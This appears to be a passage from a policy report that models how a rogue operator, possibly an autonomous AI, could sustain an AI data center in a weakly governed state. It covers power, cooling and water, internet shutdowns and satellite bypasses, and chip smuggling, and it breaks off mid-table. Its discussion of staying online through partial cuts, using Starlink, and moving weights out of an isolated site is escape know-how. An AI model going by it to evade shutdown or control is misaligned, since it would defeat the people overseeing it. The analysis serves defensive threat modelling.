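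Relative to revenue, power cuts also cost the owner of AI chips more than they cost a miner. A miner whose rigs stand idle saves on electricity, its largest expense. The owner of an idle H100 saves only about 9 cents an hour in electricity at Ethiopia's current average tariff, and loses $2 an hour in rental value.

A rogue operator might replace missing hydropower with diesel, which it can afford because power is such a small part of its costs. Running a 10 MW site on diesel alone would cost about $1.8 million a month, which is bearable for one dry season. Most miners could not pay that, because their margins disappear when the price of power rises by a few cents.

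AI chips also need a more stable power supply than mining rigs. Each rig works alone, so if the voltage drops, it restarts and loses almost nothing. In a training run, thousands of chips share one calculation, and a fault in a few of them can halt the rest until the operator reloads the last saved state. An AI site therefore needs batteries and careful wiring that a mine doesn't. Running copies of a finished model is closer to mining, because each group of 32 H100s can fail without stopping the others. Training and running models both require better network links than mining, which exchanges very little data with the outside world, and the newest chips need liquid cooling, while rigs use fans.

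Several American companies have converted mines despite these differences. In 2024 Core Scientific agreed to convert some of its mines for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. At Denton, Texas, it kept the site and its grid connection but had to rebuild the halls with liquid cooling, backup power and much better network links. The work ran months late, even with American contractors and plenty of money. Crusoe left mining altogether. It built the Abilene data center that OpenAI uses on a new site, with far more power than any flare could supply.

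Paraguay's government now wants AI companies to use the power that attracted bitcoin miners. According to MercoPress (2026), it introduced a special tariff for AI and cloud computing in early 2026 over the objections of energy experts. The Asunción Times' *AI Electricity Rates* reports that the tariff is stable for 15 years and excludes bitcoin mining. President Santiago Peña has also announced an agreement with Taiwan for AI data centers that would use 1,000 MW. Biodiversidad LA, an environmental publication critical of the plan, compares this to the output of one and a half of Itaipú's generators.

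The Itaipú dam could probably supply a 1 GW site. It produced about 67 TWh in 2024, a dry year, and Paraguay's half averaged about 3,800 MW. Paraguay had around 1,500 MW left to sell to Brazil after its own consumption. A 1 GW site would take two-thirds of that surplus, and the end of the miners' contracts in 2027 could free several hundred megawatts more. Paraguay is an exception to the rule that small countries cannot power a gigawatt site, though an operator would need an agreement with the government to get the power.

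## Cooling and water in hot countries

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A 10 MW site gives off as much heat as 5,000 electric room heaters running day and night. In a hot country, removing that heat takes a lot of water or some extra electricity, and a cooling failure can stop a whole site within minutes. But companies already run large data centers in the Gulf and the humid tropics, and climate alone probably doesn't rule out any country.

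### From the chip to the outside air

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes how a series of loops carries heat out of a data center. In the server room, fans blow cool air over the chips, or pumps push a liquid, usually water with or without antifreeze, through metal plates on the chips. The warm air or liquid passes its heat to another water loop, which many data centers cool with a chiller. A chiller is a large refrigerator whose compressor uses electricity to move heat from cool water to warmer water, which can then release the heat outdoors.

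Most sites release the heat through a dry cooler or a cooling tower. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over pipes of warm water. It can cool the water to about 5°C above the air temperature. A cooling tower sprays water into moving air, and the part that evaporates carries heat away. A tower can reach lower temperatures than a dry cooler, especially in a desert, but humid air slows evaporation. If either one cools the water enough by itself, the operator can switch off the chiller and save a lot of electricity.

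Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.3 means that cooling and losses add 30 percent to the computers' use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site uses per kWh its computers use. Companies usually report both as annual averages.

### How much water evaporation takes

Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30°C takes 2.43 million joules. A site that got rid of all its heat this way would need:

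water per day (kg) = heat in watts × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2.43 million

For 10 MW, this comes to about 356,000 kg, or 356 cubic metres.

A cooling tower uses more water than it evaporates because minerals build up in the remaining water, and the operator has to drain some of it. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, calculate the amount drained as evaporation ÷ (C − 1), where C is how many times more concentrated the minerals become than in the fresh supply. They assume C is 9, which brings the total for 10 MW to 400 cubic metres a day. With very hard water, an operator might have to drain the tower when C reached 3, which would raise the total to about 530 cubic metres a day.

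Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is working on a water project in Indonesia that will supply 200 million litres a year to nearly 6,000 people in villages near the company's data centers, according to AWS's *Indonesia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026). That is about 91 litres per person per day, and the last column of the table uses this rate.

| Facility power | Water evaporated per day | Total with drainage (C = 9) | People who could live on the total |
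|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 36 m³ | 40 m³ | 440 |
| 10 MW | 356 m³ | 400 m³ | 4,400 |
| 100 MW | 3,560 m³ | 4,000 m³ | 44,000 |
| 1 GW | 35,600 m³ | 40,000 m³ | 440,000 |

Trucks could supply the 1 MW site with water. The 10 MW site would need 13 tanker loads of water a day, compared with two loads of diesel if it generated its own power, so a well, a river or a connection to a town's mains would be more practical. A 100 MW site would use nearly as much water as a town of 50,000 people, enough for the residents of such a town to notice in a dry year.

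Other places have plenty of water. The 1 GW site would use less than half a cubic metre per second, a tiny fraction of the flow of a river large enough for a major dam. On the coast, an operator could desalinate seawater, which takes about 3.5 kWh per cubic metre and would add less than 1 percent to the site's electricity use.

Actual water use depends on the weather and the equipment. Zhang and colleagues' model gives a WUE of 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kWh, with the highest values in hot, dry places. AWS's data centers in Jakarta averaged 2.85 in 2025, or about 530 cubic metres a day for a 10 MW site. Those in Singapore averaged 1.57, or 290 cubic metres a day, according to AWS's *Singapore Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026). The simple calculation gives a figure between the two.

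AWS's Singapore sites together withdrew about 4,900 cubic metres of water a day, all of it treated wastewater. A data center therefore doesn't have to compete for drinking water, though few weakly governed states have treatment plants as good as Singapore's.

### Saving water costs electricity

Operators can avoid nearly all of this water use with dry coolers or air-cooled chillers. In older figures, Microsoft reported that its Singapore data centers used 0.01 litres of water per kWh and had a PUE of 1.34. AWS's PUE there was 1.30 in 2025, so Microsoft's nearly dry sites needed about 3 percent more electricity for the same computing. Differences between the buildings could explain some or all of that gap.

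The penalty can be much larger. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026), a study of water use at American data centers, considers dry-cooled sites with PUEs as high as 2.0, at which only half the electricity reaches the computers. Hot weather increases the penalty because chillers need more electricity to release heat into hot air. Humidity affects dry coolers less, but it makes evaporative cooling less effective.

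Generating the extra electricity may also use water. Masanet shows that estimates for American hydropower range from about 4 to 84 litres per kWh, depending on how much of a reservoir's evaporation the analyst attributes to electricity. However, the reservoir would lose most of that water whether or not a data center bought the power.

AWS's *UAE Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives an average PUE of 1.36 for 2023 and 1.25 for 2025, and its *Bahrain Sustainability Fact Sheet* gives 1.33 for 2025. AWS published no water figures for either country, so the PUEs don't rule out heavy use of evaporative cooling. The table compares these PUEs with Microsoft's worldwide average and applies each to a 10 MW site.

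| Data centers | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) | IT power from 10 MW | Water per day at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE | 1.25 | not published | 8.0 MW | unknown |
| AWS, Bahrain | 1.33 | not published | 7.5 MW | unknown |
| AWS, Singapore | 1.30 | 1.57 | 7.7 MW | 290 m³ |
| Microsoft, Singapore (older figures) | 1.34 | 0.01 | 7.5 MW | 2 m³ |
| AWS, Jakarta | 1.29 | 2.85 | 7.8 MW | 530 m³ |
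| Microsoft, worldwide | 1.17 | 0.27 | 8.5 MW | 55 m³ |

A site as efficient as AWS's in Bahrain would have about 12 percent less power for its computers than one that matched Microsoft's worldwide average. This loss is modest, and the compute estimates for the four reference sites already allow for about this much overhead.

A rogue operator would probably do somewhat worse than Amazon, which has experienced staff and good equipment. Annual averages also understate how much power cooling takes on the hottest afternoons. If the power supply is fixed, the operator has to either install fewer chips or run fewer of them during those hours.

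### Denser racks and warmer water

In 2021 a typical rack, or cabinet of servers, drew about 7 kW, little enough for fans to cool easily. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 system, a late version of the Blackwell generation, draws 135 kW and sometimes 155 kW, according to Lenovo, which sells it. Air can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so the leading systems now require liquid cooling. For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kW per rack.

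This makes the newest chips harder to install in an ordinary building. An operator with H100s can still use air-cooled servers. A 1 MW site can also run a few Blackwell racks without building a water system, because Supermicro (2025) offers units that move 180 or 240 kW from a rack's liquid into the room's air. The room then needs powerful air conditioning to move the heat outside.

The newest systems also accept much warmer liquid, which matters more in a hot country. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes fanless Rubin racks whose coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. A dry cooler can produce 45°C water when the outside air is no hotter than about 40°C. Nvidia expects some climates to need chillers for perhaps 1 percent of the year, though it has an interest in making its product sound easy to cool.

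Zhang and colleagues used weather data from 57 cities to calculate, for each climate zone, how warm the water supplied to the racks would have to be for a site to run without chillers at least 99.5 percent of the time. With evaporative cooling, 33°C was enough in every zone, while dry coolers needed 49°C to cover every zone. At 45°C, dry coolers were enough on 77 percent of the world's land.

A simulation of Tampa, Florida, suggests that warm-water cooling helps in humid heat too. In *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), a warm-water plant had a higher PUE than a conventional chilled-water plant in only 9 percent of the year's hours. All of those hours came in cool, dry weather with the computers at a quarter of full load. Tampa's humid summers did reduce the time the dry cooler could provide enough cooling on its own.

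Warmer cooling water makes both servers and pumps use more power. Zhang and colleagues estimate that servers use 0.28 percent more power for each extra degree, so raising the water from 30°C to 45°C would add about 4 percent. A GB300 rack also needs three times as much flow at 45°C as at 25°C, and pushing that water through the rack takes about eight times the pressure. Pumping power therefore rises 24-fold, but it should stay below 1 kW per rack because it starts very low.

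A GB300 rack still releases about 10 percent of its heat into the room, and Lenovo limits the room's air to 35°C. A GB300 site in the Gulf would therefore need some air conditioning even if dry coolers handled the rest of the heat. Rubin removes this requirement, but an operator that could get only older chips would still need the air conditioning.

### Dust, thin air and dirty water

The air temperature limit falls with altitude because thin air carries away less heat. Lenovo lowers it by 1°C for every 300 metres and supports the GB300 only up to 1,524 metres. Nairobi, at about 1,800 metres, and Addis Ababa, at about 2,350, are both higher. Exceeding the altitude limit is probably a bigger problem for the warranty than for the chips, since both cities have mild weather and liquid does most of the cooling. An operator could compensate for the thin air with bigger fans or a cooler room.

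Dust clogs filters and coats the fins of dry coolers, which then need regular washing. Salt in sea air corrodes metal. Lenovo calls for fine filters on incoming air and for corrosion of copper and silver to stay below 20 nanometres a month. Hydrogen sulphide could easily push corrosion past that limit, and it occurs around some of the oil wells and geothermal fields that offer cheap energy. A liquid-cooled building can stay nearly sealed, so it is easier to protect than one that cools its servers with outdoor air.

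Dirty water inside the loops does slower damage. Lenovo's cooling standards describe mineral scale, clogged plates, bacteria, and corrosion that can make pinhole leaks in copper tubes after about two years. Water that passes through the servers has to be purified, nearly free of bacteria and chemically treated, which Lenovo makes a condition of its warranty. A technician has to keep testing the water.

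Closed cooling loops don't need much water. Masanet's rule of thumb suggests that filling the chilled-water loop at a 10 MW site takes two to four tanker loads of water, which the operator would rarely have to replace. Cooling towers use far more, but they can run on much dirtier water if the operator drains them more often.

### When cooling stops

The water in the loops gives an operator a little time if the outdoor equipment fails. By the same rule of thumb, a data center's chilled-water loop holds 600 to 2,000 litres for each 135 kW rack. If the pumps kept running but no heat left the building, that water would warm by 1 to 3°C a minute. Water that started at 30°C would reach the 45°C limit in 5 to 15 minutes. At a site already running at 45°C, the operator would have to reduce the load immediately.

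A pump failure is much more sudden, because only the liquid in the rack is left to absorb the heat. If the rack holds 50 litres, that liquid would warm by about 35°C a minute. The chips would slow down and then switch themselves off, probably in well under a minute. This usually protects the hardware, but all the work on those chips stops.

On an unreliable grid, both the servers and the cooling pumps need backup power, and the operator needs spare pumps. Warm-water systems recover faster from an outage because their pumps and fans restart almost at once when power returns, while a chiller can take several minutes.

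Cooling failures happen in rich countries too. In July 2022 Google and Oracle data centers in London lost cooling when the temperature reached 40°C, an ordinary summer temperature in the Gulf. In October 2023 a contractor's mistake during an upgrade, rather than the tropical climate, caused a cooling fault at an Equinix data center in Singapore. The fault disrupted two banks for hours, and about 2.5 million transactions failed.

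### The hottest places

Abu Dhabi was the most difficult city in Zhang and colleagues' model. Dry coolers could work there nearly all year only if the cooling water could be as warm as 50°C, and few products can run consistently above 45°C, according to Upsite, a data center cooling company. An operator in Abu Dhabi could run a chiller during the hottest hours or spray water on the coolers.

An operator could also shut down the data center during the hottest hours, as one in Kenya could during the evening power shortage. If the air was above 40°C for six hours a day over four months, shutting down for those hours would reduce the year's computing time by 8 percent.

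The 23 percent of land where 45°C water isn't warm enough probably includes much of the Sahara and Arabia, and so parts of several weakly governed states. But a place falls into this group if dry coolers alone would be inadequate for more than 44 hours a year, which is far from ruling out a data center. Malaysia's Nusajaya site, near Singapore, shows that constant humid heat doesn't prevent the construction of hundreds of megawatts of capacity either.

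Small cooling systems are also fairly ordinary equipment. Removing 1 MW of heat takes about as much cooling as a large hotel needs, and most capital cities have mechanics who service hotel chillers. A 100 MW site needs a hundred times as much cooling, with rows of outdoor fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts look for these fans in satellite images.

Drought is a greater danger where electricity comes from dams, as in Ethiopia, because dry coolers can't protect a site from power cuts when reservoirs run low.

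## Cables, satellite links and internet shutdowns

A data center running 100,000 AI copies that work in text needs an internet connection of only about 200 Mbit/s, which many homes in rich countries have. Almost any country could supply that. Governments often cut whole regions off from the internet, and outsiders sometimes do too, but a cluster that is cut off can keep running and mainly loses the ability to act abroad.

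### How much data the copies exchange

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries each second, measured in megabits (Mbit/s) or gigabits (Gbit/s). A byte is eight bits, so for copies that send out text:

bandwidth = copies × tokens per second per copy × bytes per token × 8

*Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) analyses traffic measurements from a study by 3GPP, the body that sets mobile network standards. Text sent to a chat model took 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per token. At 5 bytes per token and 50 tokens per second, 100,000 copies of a model would send a total of 200 Mbit/s.

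Services that show text as the model writes it send far more data, because they wrap every few tokens in labels and other information. In Bouazizi's figures, this raised the total to about 400–440 bytes per token. A rogue operator could avoid this overhead by sending finished text in batches. Much of an agent's output is also reasoning that doesn't need to be sent.

Agents need more bandwidth when they read web pages, call outside services or handle images. In the same study, a personal assistant agent sent and received about 530 kilobytes per task and took 11.4 seconds per task on a good connection. Some of that data was the agent's instructions and history, which it repeatedly sent to a model hosted elsewhere. At a site that ran its own model, this traffic would be internal.

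Operating remote machines takes more bandwidth. The agent in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) takes a screenshot at every step, or about every five seconds. The table assumes 500 kilobytes per screenshot and 2 Mbit/s for video. The 1,200 copies are the low case for a 1 MW site.

| What each copy exchanges | Per copy | 1,200 copies | 100,000 copies |
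|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent in batches | 2 kbit/s | 2.4 Mbit/s | 200 Mbit/s |
| Text streamed as the model writes it | 176 kbit/s | 210 Mbit/s | 18 Gbit/s |
| Personal assistant traffic | 370 kbit/s | 450 Mbit/s | 37 Gbit/s |
| Screenshots of a remote machine | 800 kbit/s | 960 Mbit/s | 80 Gbit/s |
| Continuous video | 2 Mbit/s | 2.4 Gbit/s | 200 Gbit/s |

Côte d'Ivoire used 963 Gbit/s of international bandwidth in December 2023, according to Africa Bandwidth Maps. Batched text from 100,000 copies would add 0.02 percent to that, while screenshots would add 8 percent, enough for the country's telecom companies to notice.

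Hacking and programming mostly involve text, so the lower rows probably apply to only some of a rogue operator's copies. Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, found that text exchanges moved far less data than images did. They also recorded a coding agent, but for only one 15-minute session. Apart from one large file download, its incoming traffic was lighter than that of an ordinary streamed chat. An agent stealing large databases would generate much heavier traffic.

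### Bringing in a model or a training set

An operator also has to get the model to the site. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up a little over a terabyte. Training needs much more data. Recent large training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens, and 30 trillion tokens at 5 bytes each come to 150 terabytes.

| Link speed | 1 terabyte of weights | 150 terabytes of training text |
|---|---|---|
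| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 3.8 years |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4.6 months |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 2 weeks |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 33 hours |

Even a poor connection can therefore deliver a model in days. The training text would be slow to download at 100 Mbit/s, but one person could carry it on seven large hard drives. A collection of images and video could be many times larger. Once the data has arrived, the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, unless the operator splits the run across several sites.

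### Cables, landing stations and neighbours

Most international internet traffic travels through submarine cables, which are bundles of glass fibers on the seabed. Each cable joins the networks on land at a coastal building called a landing station. Landlocked countries reach these cables through their neighbors' networks. Ethiopia, for example, depends on land routes through countries such as Djibouti. Power companies often run optical fiber along their high-voltage lines, so a remote site next to a hydroelectric dam may already have fiber nearby.

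A few firms and consortia control most of these routes. Google owns Equiano, which runs down Africa's west coast, and the data center company Equinix owns MainOne, according to TechCentral. Both owners are American, so the US government could order them to stop serving a rogue site. But a cable owner usually sells capacity to telecom companies and may not know who those companies' customers are. The local telecom company could also send the site's traffic over another cable.

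The Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024) lists only one submarine cable, ACE, for each of Gambia, Guinea and Liberia. According to the report, a suspected underwater rock slide off Côte d'Ivoire cut ACE and three other cables on 14 March 2024. The table combines the report's cable counts with that day's lowest traffic levels from Africa Bandwidth Maps.

| Country | Submarine cables | Lowest traffic, share of normal |
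|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | none (landlocked) | 21% |
| Niger | none (landlocked) | 77% |
| Guinea | 1 | 23% |
| Liberia | 1 | 38% |
| Namibia | 2 | 56% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 5 | 14% |
| Ghana | 5 | 16% |
| Nigeria | 7 | 69% |

The number of cables a country had was a poor guide to how well it coped. Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana had five each but lost the most traffic, because four of the five passed through the site of the slide. The Internet Society counts Gambia and Togo among 13 affected countries, but Africa Bandwidth Maps reports normal traffic in both.

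Service recovered before the cables were repaired, as operators moved traffic to Equiano, which the slide had missed, and to a cable from Angola to Latin America (McLeod, 2024). SAT-3 was working again by 6 April, after 23 days. WACS took 47 days to repair, until 30 April, and MainOne was still awaiting a repair expected to finish around 11 May, according to Total Telecom's *West African subsea cables finally repaired* (2024). The nearest suitable ships had been a continent away. These delays were not unusual. TeleGeography's *Beyond the Red Sea Blues* gives repair times of 30 to 43 days for three cables in the region in 2023.

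On 6 September 2025, cuts near Jeddah damaged several Red Sea cables and slowed connections in countries including India and Pakistan (Fortune, *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East*, 2025). Microsoft rerouted its cloud service's traffic and had stopped detecting problems by the end of the day (Barton, *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut*, 2025). Microsoft also warned that full repairs to the cables could take weeks or months (Windows Central, *Microsoft links Red Sea cable cuts to global internet slowdown*).

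A site running text-based agents could probably stay online through accidents like these. If Côte d'Ivoire's traffic fell to 14 percent of its 2023 level, about 135 Gbit/s would remain, more than 600 times what 100,000 copies need for batched text. The operator would have to persuade or pay a telecom company to give it priority over others who wanted the remaining capacity.

### Shutdowns by the host government

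Governments also cut connections on purpose. A ministry, regulator or security agency orders telecom companies to cut service, and the companies usually comply because they need their licences. They can turn off mobile data, slow connections until they are unusable, or withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send data. When part of MainOne's network lost its routes during the 2024 cable failure, its website was unreachable until they returned, according to Cloudflare's *Undersea cable failures cause Internet disruptions for multiple African countries*.

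The digital-rights group Access Now counts internet shutdowns each year. Its report *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) lists at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Myanmar and India accounted for just over half of the 2025 total. The total is a poor measure of the danger to a data center, because many shutdowns were local and 94 were blocks on particular platforms, such as WhatsApp.

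Complete national blackouts are rarer but can last for days or longer. Tanzania cut off the whole country for five days around its election in October 2025. In January 2026 Iran imposed one of its longest and most thorough blackouts during mass protests, and Uganda cut internet access during its election. In 2025 Togo instead throttled connections from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months.

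These governments shut down the internet to silence the public, and they often spare users they need. During Iran's 2019 blackout, banks and many other domestic services kept working while nearly all foreign traffic stopped. A site under a ruler's protection might also keep its connection. A shutdown limited to mobile data would not affect a leased fiber line.

The government of a weakly governed state may not control the line that connects a given area to the internet. An area held by a militia may get its internet from across the border, in which case only the neighbouring country can switch it off. A country can also lose its connection because of another country's politics. On 23 October 2025, while Cameroon was counting votes, a fault at a cable landing station disrupted its internet for 17 hours. The Central African Republic, which depends on cables through Cameroon, had problems for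 15 hours. Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering because service returned so quickly, though this is suggestive rather than proof.

### Isolation imposed from outside

Outsiders imposed 18 of the shutdowns that Access Now counted for 2025. Thailand cut links into Myanmar and Cambodia, and China cut off villages in Myanmar's Kachin State. Ukrainian hackers disrupted two Russian internet providers, and Russian missiles damaged the power supply that Ukrainian networks needed. A hacker group claimed responsibility for an internet outage in Yemen's capital that lasted little more than an hour.

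A government can isolate an area most easily when its own companies supply the connection, as Thailand's did. Otherwise it needs several foreign companies to cooperate, or it has to disable the connection by hacking or bombing. Persuading only some of the companies is not enough. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russian customers, but Russia stayed online through other carriers.

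Cutting off a country's internet to disconnect one building would also deprive millions of people of banking, news and emergency calls. Governments might accept that to stop a catastrophe, but probably not to stop a 1 MW site from stealing money. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers shutting down the internet worldwide in response to a dangerous AI that has already spread around the globe. A single known site calls for a much narrower response, such as cutting the fiber that serves it. That takes only a shovel and control of the road beside the fiber, but whoever controls the area could repair it within days.

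### Satellite service as the way round

A satellite terminal lets a site bypass both the cables and the local telecom companies. Low-orbit services such as SpaceX's Starlink use satellites a few hundred kilometres up. Bouazizi's test profile for such a service has a download speed of 100 Mbit/s and an upload speed of 15 Mbit/s. At those speeds, one terminal could carry batched text for 1,200 copies, and 14 terminals could do so for 100,000. Screenshots for 1,200 copies would take about ten terminals. Terminals close together share the same satellites' capacity, so hundreds at one site would not all reach full speed.

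A terabyte of weights would take 22 hours to download through one terminal, or about six days to upload. Companies in many countries sell older services that use satellites much farther away. These links are slower and add a noticeable delay, but their profile still allows uploads at 3 Mbit/s, just enough for batched text from 1,200 copies.

AI agents cope well with poor links. In the measurements that Bouazizi analyses, a personal-assistant agent completed all 200 tasks across ten network profiles, though its average time per task rose from 11.4 seconds to 24.4 on the distant-satellite profile and 26.6 on a congested 1 Mbit/s link. These results may be too favourable, because the software meant to drop a few packets at random on the satellite links seems to have dropped none, and real satellite links in bad weather could be worse.

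Starlink's more serious weakness is that one company can switch it off. After Thailand cut off their internet access in February 2025, scam compounds in Myanmar installed many Starlink receivers, an AFP investigation found (Arab News' *SpaceX says ‘disabled’ 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers*). On 21 October SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 kits near suspected compounds. It was unclear when they had gone offline (The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*).

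Starlink had no licence in Myanmar, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*, but thousands of terminals evidently worked there anyway. SpaceX acted after press reports and political pressure, announcing that it had disabled terminals more than eight months after Thailand's cut. The following month, the US Justice Department issued seizure warrants for terminals in the compounds and indicated that SpaceX should disable them. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* describes the company's response as minimal. Some compounds reportedly went back to fiber.

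SpaceX could also cut off a single site. Its terminals determine their own position to find the satellites, so the company can disable every terminal in a small area without affecting the rest of the country.

Local authorities have also been cutting off satellite users. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 satellite shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. Eight were in Myanmar, where six armed or official groups closed Starlink cafés, arrested owners and confiscated equipment. Syria also seized terminals, and Iran made unauthorised use a crime and later jammed signals. A local group needs little more than a truck to remove the dishes from a site's roof, though it is unlikely to do so if the site is paying it.

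### Whether a cut-off cluster keeps working

Training does not need the internet once the data and software are on site. In October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI announced that it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI still has its staff, suppliers and internal networks, so it is in a much easier position than a besieged site. But a 10 MW site that lost its connection on the first day of an eleven-month training run could still finish the run if its power and spare parts held out. Someone could then carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive.

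Cutting all of a site's internet links would immediately stop the copies there from attacking foreign hospitals or power companies. Copies already running on rented servers abroad would carry on. The isolated copies could still write software or plan the next attack, but they could not try it on a real target or download new research.

A partial cut would achieve much less. If only one token in ten had to leave the building, 100,000 copies would need 20 Mbit/s, which two satellite terminals could carry. The operator would need only one or two open links, so outsiders would have to find and close nearly every link. Blocking the faster links would still slow down agents that work with images or steal large amounts of data.

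Isolation also cuts off the site's income, while the operator still has to pay for fuel and local protection. A human operator with savings or partners abroad could pay those bills for some time. An AI system with no human partners would lose access to its money and its only way to instruct the people who deliver the fuel.

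## Getting AI chips into the country

Even an operator that generates its own electricity and carries in its data by hand has to import its AI chips, because no weakly governed state makes them. The United States restricts the export of these chips to many countries, but smugglers have repeatedly obtained thousands at a time, enough for a site of several megawatts. A 1 GW site would need about as many chips as smugglers are thought to have moved into China in two years.

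### Where the chips come from

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Packaging lines must then join each processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply in large amounts. In an April 2026 report, the US House Select Committee on the CCP says that packaging capacity is short and that all three memory makers expected demand to exceed supply in 2026. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished chips into servers, usually eight to a machine.

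Every chip starts out with a serial number and a known first buyer. But American chip companies often don't know where their products end up, according to Grunewald and Fist's 2025 paper for the think tank CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so it has little reason to ask more questions than it must.

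### Which countries need a licence

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US agency that runs export controls, formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 and put narrower requirements in its place. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence in these cases:

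- The chips are going to a country that the US lists as a security or missile-proliferation concern or has placed under an arms embargo. The embargoed countries include Myanmar, Libya, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo.
- The chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt.
- The exporter knows that a data center, wherever it is, will supply a significant amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

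The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or a site of about 1.3 MW.

Kenya, Nigeria and Paraguay are on none of these lists. A company there can import thousands of Blackwell chips without a licence, as long as neither it nor its parent is based in an embargoed country and the seller doesn't know of a forbidden use. The legal barrier varies widely between weakly governed states, since a company in Myanmar needs a licence for even a single server. The barrier is lowest in some states that have surplus hydropower or a usable grid.

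The controls cover only the most advanced data center chips. Nvidia's L20 falls just below the limit, and Chinese companies can buy it freely. It has about an eighth of the H100's speed and delivers less than a third as much compute for the same power. The more capable H200 is still controlled, but since January the US has considered exports to China case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

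The US can add countries to the November list at any time. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Kenya's government would take this threat seriously, unlike a militia that exports nothing to the US.

Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips are. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two related bills into the annual defence bill. This was the last approval needed to include them, but Congress has not yet passed the defence bill.

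### How many chips smugglers have moved

China offers the best evidence of how well the export controls work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. These figures exclude chips abroad that Chinese companies rent remotely.

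The researchers estimated the total from both ends of the trade. On the export side, they listed court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had gone missing or had allegedly gone to China, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The researchers lowered this figure to allow for false accusations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption was that investigators detect a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. A simulation that drew repeatedly from these ranges gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

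The China-side estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. It assumes between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. Its median is 700,000. The published estimate combines this result with the export-side one, giving more weight to the export side.

The exact figure is not very reliable, because the detection rate is borrowed partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and two cases supply almost 90 percent of the 282,000 H100e. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Supermicro and two associates of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least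 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia conducted its own inventory and found about 86,000 of them. No court has established where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

Other estimates are similar, though they aren't independent. Grunewald and Fist put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023 they had given roughly even odds that the number would pass 12,500. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, started from their figure to estimate 452,000 H100e over 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI adapted their method for its count of dealers. Large-scale smuggling is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate on 3 December that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China.

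The table lists the main cases from these studies and the House committee's report, along with the size of site that the chips in each case could fill. Most of the schemes used intermediary companies in third countries.

| Case | Chips | Site they could fill |
|---|---|---|
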